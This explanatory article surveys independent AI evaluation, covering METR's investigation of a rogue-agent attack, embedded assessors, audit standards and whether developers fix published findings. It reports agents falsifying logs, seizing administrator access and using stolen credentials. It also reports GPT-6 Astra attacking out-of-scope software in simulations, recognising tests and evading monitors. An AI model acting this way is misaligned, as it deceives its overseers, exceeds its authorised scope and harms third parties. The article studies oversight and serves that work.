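METR's best check tested whether OpenAI had given it the right transcripts. The researchers took 100 random messages from the message board and searched the transcripts for the action that produced each one. If OpenAI had left out many of the agents, many messages would have had no identifiable author. METR concluded that the agents in its transcripts were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the board's activity.

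This is good evidence, but it is limited by the sample of 100 messages. Even if the researchers had traced all 100, the Wilson interval would run from about 96 to 100 per cent, so missing agents could still have written about 2,300 of the roughly 63,000 messages on the board. Both sets of data also came from OpenAI, so the check would not have shown whether the company had removed the same agents from both. There is no sign that it did.

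METR had to trust OpenAI on several other points. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and METR saw nothing to suggest otherwise. OpenAI also said that the main model was a research model not intended for production, and METR did not investigate whether that model might have contributed to later products, for example by generating training data.

The agents made the evidence less reliable. Some had learned to run one command while the log showed another, and METR found falsified entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts. The falsified entries all looked like small tests, but more skilful falsification would have been harder to spot. By 19 July, a day before OpenAI copied the message board, the agents had also gained administrator access to the system that held it. METR thinks it unlikely that they altered the messages but can't rule it out.

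There was also far too much material for three people to read, so they delegated most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models known to have taken part in the attack. These agents produced more than a thousand pages. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two datasets. The analysis also failed to make clear that an agent in the incident had acted deceptively when it used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent description.

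METR saw no specific case of its analysis agents lying, but it isn't confident that it would have noticed. An AI agent summarising evidence about another AI may be biased. However, three people couldn't have covered the material in six days without the agents, and they did check some of the work by hand.

The report is therefore good evidence of what the agents did on the message board, but weaker evidence of why they did it. It isn't an endorsement of OpenAI's own report, which came out the same day and which METR had not seen beforehand. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) covers the reports together and notes that OpenAI had still not disclosed everything.

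### Nonprofits, government bodies and commercial firms

On its website, METR labels each evaluation report "Partnership" or "No company involvement". Of the 15 reports listed, 12 are partnerships, all on models from OpenAI or Anthropic. The other three cover Chinese models from the DeepSeek and Qwen families. Readers can tell from the labels whether a company was involved, but not whether involvement makes METR more lenient. Checking that would require reports of both kinds on similar models from the same developer.

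The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) doesn't need to win customers, because the government funds it. It can also help set standards, since it belongs to an international network of government institutes that has issued guidance for outside evaluators, partly to make their results easier to compare. But a government body may have political reasons to keep quiet, as the unpublished CAMLIS report suggests. It also depends on companies for early access. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that safety testing still relies on developers' voluntary cooperation.

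Commercial firms can grow quickly, since each new client helps pay for more staff. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic has partnered with the consulting company Accenture to create a full evaluation practice. The usual danger to a firm's independence is that the client can hire someone else next time. But a firm with hundreds of clients may be better able to risk losing one than a nonprofit that needs access to two or three laboratories, so commercial status alone doesn't determine how independent an evaluator is.

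All three kinds of evaluator have to accept roughly what the developer offers. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), a review of earlier research, points out that developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form. It also notes that people from the Global South are under-represented among evaluators, so a panel of independent experts may still miss problems that mostly affect users there.

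### NPR on OpenAI's embedded assessors

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. Ten days later, OpenAI published four areas it wanted assessors to examine and seven principles for their work. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one principle gives the company time to fix problems before findings are published. Without a deadline, the company could use this principle to delay unfavorable findings.

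On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, including METR, Apollo Research and the interpretability company Goodfire. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found that the organisations' access was much narrower than an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees at all. Apollo's staff may speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else contacts them, they must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. None of the assessors can read Slack, where employees discuss their work.

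These limits matter most for problems nobody has thought to ask about. An assessor can request a document only after learning that it exists, and an employee who has noticed something wrong may not want to raise it through a process the company controls.

OpenAI told NPR that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak with more employees, and that the company expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. It is giving them some internal models and information about training. They may publish their findings after OpenAI removes confidential information.

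One of the critics, Tomek Korbak, said that OpenAI was quietly retreating from Altman's promise. Korbak knows what useful access looks like, having been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack, but also has a grievance, because OpenAI had by then fired Korbak and two other employees who worked on safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the programme falls short of the promise, but praises the choice of assessors and points out that nobody was forcing OpenAI to run it.

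*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published by the research organisation GovAI, recommends more demanding terms, including continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a clear route for raising urgent concerns. The paper also suggests rotating evaluators so that they don't grow too comfortable with their hosts, and warns that a developer with too much control over evaluators' notes could undermine the assessment.

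Better access wouldn't solve every problem. In a September NPR story, Huo also reported doubts about the state of the science. For one, models increasingly recognise tests. Axios describes evaluators trying to work out how a model that knows it is being watched would behave unobserved. An evaluator with no conflicts of interest could still misjudge that behaviour. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) distinguishes access from evidence in its title, and METR's trouble with its analysis agents is a good example of the difference.

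### The AEF-1 standard

AEF-1 (*Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*) is a standard and checklist for independent evaluators. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, published it in December 2025. According to Transluce's *Governance*, Transluce founded and chairs the forum.

Besides requiring a disclosure policy, the standard covers conflicts of interest, and researcher Joe Bak-Coleman is critical of how it does so. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects to these parts of it:

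1. Employment. AEF-1 includes a check on evaluators' employment, but Bak-Coleman finds that it misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers.
2. Ownership. An evaluator must disclose whether a competitor of the tested company owns part of it, but the standard doesn't expressly forbid a competitor from controlling it.
3. Personal ties. Bak-Coleman considers the rules on family, friends and colleagues too lenient.
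4. Donors. People who fund an evaluator may hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.
5. Future access. A company can reward a favourable report by inviting the evaluator back, and the standard has no remedy for this.

Bak-Coleman illustrates the gaps with an invented evaluator who leaves an AI company, gives their shares to a sibling who works there, and starts an evaluation organisation with money from their father's charity. The father has also invested in the company, which offers the evaluator a well-paid job during the evaluation.

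The first four gaps look fairly easy to close. A new version could ask about the previous two or three years, require evaluators to report job offers, and make large donors declare their investments. Future access is harder, because any evaluator who wants to examine the next model has a reason to stay on good terms with its developer. METR's footnote is evidence that this pressure affects even an organisation that takes no fees. A law that gave evaluators a right of access would weaken that pressure.

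An earlier post by Bak-Coleman, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), traced links among the forum's members and between them and the industry. For instance, a METR board member had been a founding adviser to Transluce, and Guidelight's chief executive had been a policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI. Many of the groups grew with money from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and has funded a lot of work on AI risk. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) notes that others have attacked evaluators over the same ties.

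A former employee may know where to look, so a ban on everyone with industry experience would deprive the field of much of its expertise. It is also unclear which way the funding would push an evaluator. Donors who fear an AI catastrophe might welcome alarming results, while donors who own shares in AI companies might not. Bak-Coleman dismisses predictions that AI will destroy humanity as "crank claims", and so disagrees with many of these groups about what evaluators should worry about. The gaps in AEF-1 are a problem whoever is right.

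There is little evidence that evaluators have adopted the AEF-1 standard. Transluce wrote its disclosure policy to be consistent with AEF-1, but it also leads the forum that produced AEF-1. An evaluator that claims to follow the standard could publish its completed checklist with each report so readers could see its answers.

In September 2026, the AI Evaluator Forum followed the standard with *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter about evaluators who work inside companies. The letter goes further than disclosure in some respects. Under its conditions, AI companies should not own or govern the evaluators, have other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on the findings. The forum also wants each company to admit several organisations with different expertise, and to let them explain where they disagree with one another and with the company's staff.

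The letter asks that evaluators keep "full editorial control", which is hard to reconcile with a developer's right to redact. The two might be compatible if the developer could remove only trade secrets and the evaluator could always tell readers that something important was missing, which is roughly the arrangement METR had.

### Four levels of assurance

Two evaluators can both be honest and still justify very different amounts of confidence, because one saw more than the other. *Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026 by Miles Brundage and co-authors from many organisations, proposes four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, to describe this difference:

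| Level | What the auditors rely on | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely information from the company, mainly about a particular system | The best current practice, and a baseline for all frontier developers |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and fewer company statements, with a broader look at risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions again, and evidence on a wider range of systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
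| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Suppose a developer says it monitors every AI agent its staff use. At AAL-1, auditors might read the company's description of the monitor and test it on some examples. At AAL-2, they might also inspect internal logs and interview the engineers. At AAL-4, they would need a way to verify that the logs were complete that would work even if the company had tried to fake them.

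METR's investigation doesn't fit neatly into one level. The raw transcripts and staff interviews resemble the access expected at AAL-2, but the investigation covered only one incident and excluded OpenAI's safeguards and its handling of the breach. It fell far short of AAL-4 because METR had to accept OpenAI's word that nobody had edited the transcripts.

*Frontier AI Auditing* also proposes rules that would close some of the gaps in AEF-1. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships, and people moving between a laboratory and an auditor would have to wait before starting the new job. Standard contracts would make it harder for companies to shop around for a lenient auditor. Auditors would state the assumptions behind each conclusion, which would expire if those assumptions no longer held, for instance because the developer had changed the model.

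Some co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and UL Solutions, which could gain work or influence if audits became normal. The paper's proposals would also subject these organizations to stricter rules. The paper says that not every author endorses every claim.

### The industry's view and the burden of proof

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, gives outside evaluators a smaller role. Its August 2025 report describes a process in which a company's own staff assess first what a model can do and then its safeguards. Outsiders can help at both stages "where appropriate" by confirming the company's claims, adding an independent method or supplying missing expertise (Frontier Model Forum, 2025).

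Letting a company decide when its models need outside assessment has practical advantages. Developers know their systems best, and giving outsiders access to every model would be expensive and create security risks. But the company can also skip assessments it expects to go badly, and readers would then see mostly favourable reports even if every evaluator were honest.

Some critics think the arrangement favours the companies. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* argues that evaluators let developers continue until someone proves a particular system dangerous, when developers should have to prove it safe. The essay quotes AISI's own warning that its evaluations are "not comprehensive assessments of an AI system's safety", and argues that if a test can't establish safety, passing it shouldn't count as permission to proceed.

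One reply is that evaluators can test a developer's claims instead of searching for danger in general. Apollo Research proposes that developers state specific safety claims and that embedded evaluators try to verify or falsify them. The developer would then have to explain why it believes its model is safe, and an uncheckable claim would count against it. This moves some of the burden back to the developer, but only if unsupported claims have consequences. Apollo warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings don't influence development decisions.

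Another reply is that governments set the burden of proof, and evaluators supply evidence that can persuade governments to change it. In November 2026, a METR report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research led to calls for new regulation, as NPR noted. Anthropic's cooperation had produced evidence that people could use to argue for restricting the company.

The critics could accept both replies and still object to what happens in the meantime. Nobody can currently prove that a frontier model is safe, so strictly requiring developers to do so would probably stop some development. People who think the risk includes human extinction may find that acceptable. Those who think the risks are smaller, or that other countries would carry on regardless, will prefer imperfect tests. More accurate evaluations wouldn't settle this disagreement, but evaluators can avoid making it worse by stating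 that a model that passed their tests may still be dangerous.

### Who checks the evaluators

In September 2026, California passed a law to recognise independent verification organisations, which are licensed expert bodies that would check whether an AI system meets set requirements. Candidates must show the state their expertise, independence and documented methods, but the law doesn't require developers to hire one. Illinois will require yearly outside audits of large developers from 2028, and Connecticut has started a pilot with up to five verification organisations. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER AI Act, would require an assessment every six months by organisations licensed through the Department of Commerce. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls of mandatory audits.

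Kalkar and colleagues propose a design for such a system. A separate oversight body, inside or outside government, would decide which organisations qualify and check that they continue to. A common fund would pay the qualified evaluators, so a developer would still bear some of the cost but couldn't withhold a fee because it disliked a report. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* makes a similar proposal, with eligibility rules that would include a record in red teaming and strong internal security.

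Evaluators would issue both favourable and unfavourable findings and document their reasons. Each finding would cover a specific version, use and setting. An approval of Quill, the model behind the imaginary bookshop's chatbot, would therefore not extend to ShelfBot, and an approval of ShelfBot would not extend to a pharmacy's chatbot. This would prevent a company from advertising a narrow result as a general guarantee, but it would require many more evaluations. Kalkar and colleagues would limit the requirement to riskier uses, such as screening job applicants, and exempt less risky ones, such as drafting emails.

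They also object that current laws concentrate on catastrophic risks from the largest developers and neglect everyday harm in the businesses that use AI. Rumman Chowdhury and another of the four authors work for Humane Intelligence's public benefit corporation, which may gain if more businesses need evaluations. The point is still good, because an audit for bioweapons risk would not have found the meal planner's problem with nut allergies.

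The system would depend on bodies to set standards, accredit evaluators and settle disputes, which Kalkar and colleagues describe as "nascent". *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the US board that oversees company accountants. Such a body could check a sample of evaluations in confidence, including material the public can't see. It would face the same questions about money and influence as the evaluators, though its budget would not depend on a single developer's approval.

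Under the White House accord, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Reuters reported the deadline in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before they have standards to audit against.

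Neither deadline is for publishing an audit report, so a company could meet both without the public learning what its auditor found. OpenAI presents its agreements with the four embedded assessors as fulfilling its commitments under the accord, and Mowshowitz considers this plausible. If so, what the public sees of the assessors' work will depend on those agreements, which let OpenAI redact confidential information first.

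## Checking whether a published finding led to a fix

A published finding may not change the system it describes, even if it is accurate and widely read. To find out whether the developer fixed the problem, readers usually have to piece together evidence from system cards, release notes and blog posts that the developer wrote for other purposes.

### How to trace a finding

Suppose the bookshop releases ShelfBot 2.2 six weeks after the report on version 2.1. A reader can check for a fix in four steps.

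1. Identify the exact claim. Here it is that requests for a quiz got the right murderer's name out of version 2.1 in 28 of 100 conversations on the public website. This says nothing yet about a repair, but it settles what a repair would have to change. Almost any later improvement could pass as a response to "ShelfBot gives away endings".

2. Look for a response that names the finding. If the shop writes that it has added a filter because of the testers' report, that proves it knew about the finding and claims to have acted on it. A note thanking the testers proves only that it knew. Silence doesn't prove that it did nothing.

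3. Look for a change in the product. Release notes can show that something changed after the report came out, though not that the report was the reason. The developer may also have changed its promise and left the behaviour alone, as when the organisers of the 2024 DEF CON exercise added a warning to OLMo's model card.

4. Retest. The testers send version 2.2 the same prompts, the same number of times, and judge the replies by the same rule. If it now names the murderer in 3 conversations out of 100, the quiz trick almost certainly works less often than it did.

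Only a retest can show that a fix works, and retests are easy to do badly. Suppose a shop's chatbot revealed the murderers in mystery novels when asked for a quiz, and the shop released version 2.2 to fix this. If testers ask the new version for a crossword and it names 26 murderers, the shop has blocked quizzes without fixing the underlying weakness. The testers should also request a quiz without spoilers, because a chatbot that refuses all quizzes would pass the original test too.

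Comparing the old and new versions only on attacks that beat the old one can also mislead. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra refuses more of a fixed set of jailbreaks than the company's earlier models do. OpenAI acknowledges that the earlier models' lower scores are expected, because attacking models wrote the prompts specifically to break earlier GPT models. To check that Astra hadn't just learned to resist familiar attacks, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacking model it hadn't used to produce training data. Outside testers can run the same check with the prompts they withheld.

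Anyone with an account can retest a public chatbot. But testers need the developer's help to test it with its safeguards switched off or to test a version the developer has retired, and a developer that expects embarrassing results can refuse.

### The Belfer Center study

*Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published on 18 November 2026 by the Belfer Center at Harvard's Kennedy School, traced findings on a much larger scale. Stephen Casper and three co-authors collected reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, divided them into separate findings, and looked for public responses from companies and policymakers.

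| What the researchers counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Evaluation reports, March 2023 to August 2026 | 449 |
| Distinct findings about frontier models | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings | 211 |
| Findings that met the significant-risk criteria | 179 |
| Of these, findings without an adequate documented response | 154 |

To count as adverse, a finding had to be empirical, concern an identifiable model or developer, and describe something that might be a credible safety hazard under the developers' own published safety frameworks. Using these frameworks made it harder for a company to object that the researchers had invented the hazard. The researchers also set the significant-risk criteria in advance, which left them less room to choose criteria that would produce a striking result.

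The coders counted a company's response only if it was a specific mitigation, such as changing the model, adding a safeguard or restricting access. The company also had to have documented the mitigation publicly and explicitly attributed it to the finding, and the coders had to consider it proportionate. They found no qualifying response for 154 of the 179 findings (86 per cent). Policymakers responded only slightly more often. The researchers documented some policy uptake for 40 of the 211 adverse findings (about 19 per cent), and only one case involved binding action.

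The requirement for an identifiable model or developer excludes a lot of red teaming, including the unlabelled conversations from DEF CON in 2023.

### What the 86 per cent figure means

The researchers conclude that there is "limited public evidence" that developers consistently respond in a way outsiders can attribute and verify. They don't claim that AI companies ignore 86 per cent of serious safety findings, and their evidence wouldn't support that claim.

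Companies can fix problems without crediting anyone. In the Astra card, OpenAI describes a programme of internal and external testing to find and fix jailbreaks, and says it retests for those found in earlier periods. It may well have fixed weaknesses that outsiders published, but that description doesn't name any particular finding, so a coder couldn't match it to one. OpenAI also notes that its comparison scores for older models may come from later versions than those it launched, so a model can change after release while keeping its name.

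Companies may have innocent reasons for not crediting a finding. One round of retraining may address hundreds of weaknesses, and a company may not want to tell attackers which of them used to work. If companies had quietly fixed half of the 154 findings with no documented response, they would have dealt with 102 of the 179 findings, or 57 per cent. If they had fixed all 154, the published figure would still be 86 per cent. The number of working repairs could also be lower than the 25 documented responses, because a company can document a filter that doesn't work.

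The coders' judgement of what was proportionate is less likely to overturn the result. If a company blocks the exact prompt in a published jailbreak, one coder might accept this as a fix, while another might reject it because a reworded prompt still works. But to bring the share below half, critics would have to show that the coders were wrong about at least 65 of the 154 findings, which would take a serious flaw in the coding rules.

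A company named in a report from August 2026 had less than four months to respond before the study appeared, so a later count might include more responses. The 449 reports contained about two and a half findings each, so a company's decision to do nothing about one report could account for several of the 154 findings counted as failures.

By the study's coding, someone relying on companies' public statements could confirm an adequate response to only 25 of 179 significant findings. That is a problem even if the companies have been diligent in private, because a hospital choosing a model or a government deciding whether voluntary action is enough can't tell which weaknesses have been fixed. Companies that object to the figure could easily improve it by listing the outside findings they have fixed.

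### Following one finding about GPT-6 Astra

A finding by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), published a month after the last reports in the Belfer study, shows how hard it can be to check for a fix even when the evaluator gives plenty of detail. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), posted on 28 September, describes tests UK AISI ran before the model's release. The institute asked Astra to complete a cybersecurity evaluation, and other language models simulated everything Astra did there. In some runs, Astra attacked simulated open-source software projects that were outside the scope of its task, but no real system was involved.

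*GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Astra carried out a full attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 per cent. GPT-5.5 never did so in a smaller set of tests.

The finding is about what Astra tends to do with a safeguard removed and nobody supervising it, so 29.2 per cent isn't an estimate of how often customers will see an attack. AISI had switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which are designed to block this sort of activity, to see what the model would attempt without them. Astra often asked for permission first, but received only an automated message telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as permission, even after noting that no human had written it. A person who answered "no" might have prevented some of the attacks. AISI also warned that Astra may have behaved differently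 because it recognised the simulation.

OpenAI knew about the tests before AISI's post, as its system card of 3 September includes a section on AISI's evaluation. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* drew attention to the behaviour the next day on the blog of Socket, a software security company. But in the card's more favourable opening summary, OpenAI says that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope, and that it received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks.

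Both results could be right. Ordinary coding probably gives a model less reason to attack someone else's software than a hacking test does. Also, AISI's headline rate counts completed attacks, and a more capable model may finish more of those it starts. Still, a reader who saw only OpenAI's summary would expect Astra to do better than Sol on AISI's test, but it did much worse.

The system card's change log would be a natural place to respond to AISI's full report, but by 20 October it had no entry about the report. The latest entry, from the day after AISI's post, announced a set of always-on agents powered by Astra. OpenAI has answered AISI in public before, in a separate account of the institute's July tests that described what GPT-5.6 Sol had done and the instructions the agents had received. Such an account shows that a company has taken notice, but the Belfer researchers would also want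 to see a specific mitigation.

OpenAI also launched Astra with a system that monitors for misaligned behaviour whenever outside customers' agents use tools. This might catch the kind of attack AISI saw, but OpenAI says its internal use of Astra shaped the safeguard, so a reader can't credit it to AISI's finding. The monitor is also fallible. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when instructed to commit sabotage.

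AISI tried a simpler remedy. It took the ten scenarios most likely to trigger the behaviour and told Astra more plainly that anything not listed was out of scope. Full attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. Some of that drop might have happened anyway if AISI had picked the scenarios because of a few unlucky runs. But even at the overall rate of 29.2 per cent, about 14 attacks would be expected in 49 runs. The plainer instructions very probably helped, and customers could write similar ones, but they didn't stop the attacks entirely and they left the model itself unchanged.

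A proper retest would repeat the original scenarios with the public safeguards switched on, and then try them on Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November with its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). AISI examined the new model for misalignment too. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of the card, covers that examination under the heading "Misaligned! (As Found By UK AISI)". Such an examination can show whether the September problem has become less common only if it uses the same scenarios and scoring.

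OpenAI's summary gives little reason to expect a large improvement. The company reports that the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested. Even a good retest would therefore be hard to interpret, because a lower attack rate could mean either that the model had improved or that it had detected the simulation. Mowshowitz is more pessimistic. He argues that similar scores mean alignment is falling behind, because the tests are becoming more misleading and the challenge is growing.

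UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), dated 1 December, describes a later test in which the institute again disabled the safeguards and had both models attack a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. This measures whether the models can break into a network they are allowed to attack, so it isn't really a retest of the September finding, which was about attacks on software they weren't supposed to touch.

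### What companies promise in their safety frameworks

A developer's promises partly determine whether it has to answer a finding like this. Twelve AI companies have published frontier safety frameworks, documents describing how they will manage catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve frameworks in December 2025 against 65 weighted criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent.

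Many of the promises are too vague for anyone to tell whether the company has kept them. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions, including pausing development. A company that promised to let outsiders replicate its tests, or to publish the results, "as appropriate" could do neither and still keep its promise.

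Companies also score low in areas that affect how they handle the findings they receive. Most score near zero on commitments to look for unknown risks, such as through open-ended red teaming. Seven of the twelve score zero on internal audit. An internal auditor could check whether engineers had made a promised fix, and might do so even if the company never published the result.

The scoring also has weaknesses. Most of the researchers work for SaferAI, which had already published ratings of these frameworks. They based the criteria on a 2025 proposal whose lead author also co-wrote this paper, so they were grading companies against their own idea of good practice. They acknowledge that the scores involve judgement and measure what companies write, which may differ from what the companies do. For example, a developer could repair every reported flaw without having promised to do so.

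The companies can't easily dismiss the standard as unrealistic, because a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median. The scores may now be too generous. In July 2026, Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* covered a new outside review that found leading companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols.

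These documents now have some legal force. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own, though it remains unclear what counts as a violation. The fines could make developers more careful to keep their promises, but they also give developers a reason to make vague ones. A developer that promised to answer every serious outside finding within 60 days could be fined for missing the deadline, but not if it had promised nothing on the subject. The code of practice under the EU's AI Act reduces this problem by requiring developers that sign it to give regulators a framework that meets specified criteria.

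### Duties to respond, repair and verify

The Belfer Center researchers compare AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They conclude that AI companies might respond more consistently if formal arrangements modelled on those industries covered access, response, repair, verification and follow-up. American law has examples of several of these duties.

A duty to respond is the least demanding requirement. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but can't order anyone to act on its recommendations. When it sends one to the Secretary of Transportation, though, the Secretary must reply in writing within 90 days, say whether the department will adopt all, part or none of it, and give reasons for any refusal. Under a similar rule, OpenAI would have had to tell AISI by late December whether it accepted the Astra finding and what it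 intended to do. If OpenAI had answered that its classifiers already dealt with the problem, AISI could have asked to test them. Researchers repeating the Belfer study would also have far fewer cases where they had to interpret a lack of response.

A duty to repair goes further. A carmaker that discovers a safety defect must notify owners, fix it for free, and report regularly on how many vehicles it has repaired. That works because a garage can usually replace the faulty part. A similar duty would suit a broken filter or a badly configured agent, but not a flaw from training that has no known fix, or a flaw in a model that people have already downloaded. For such flaws, the nearest equivalent might be a duty to restrict what the model is allowed to do or to warn its users.

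In the drug industry, the regulator checks whether problems have been fixed. When the Food and Drug Administration sends a manufacturer a warning letter, it normally asks for a written reply within 15 working days. It may later issue a close-out letter, but only after it has evaluated the corrections, often through another inspection. AISI has the skills to do something similar for AI, but it relies on developers' cooperation and has no power to keep a case open. The outside auditors that six companies agreed to hire under the White House accord could also check fixes, if their contracts allow it.

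Drug inspectors also have written rules about how a factory should operate. There is no agreed limit on how often an AI agent may stray outside its task, so an AI regulator would have to choose one before it could close a case. Plain instructions reduced Astra's full attacks to 4 in 49 runs, and experts could reasonably disagree about whether that was good enough.

Financial regulation has a way to handle findings that are risky to publish. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the board that inspects the auditors of American public companies keeps its criticisms of an audit firm's quality controls confidential for 12 months. It can publish them only if the firm hasn't corrected the problems to the board's satisfaction by then. A similar rule for jailbreaks would give developers a strong reason to finish repairs, though the public would never learn about the weaknesses they fixed in time.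 Twelve months is also a long time in AI, where OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra as its flagship in less than three months.
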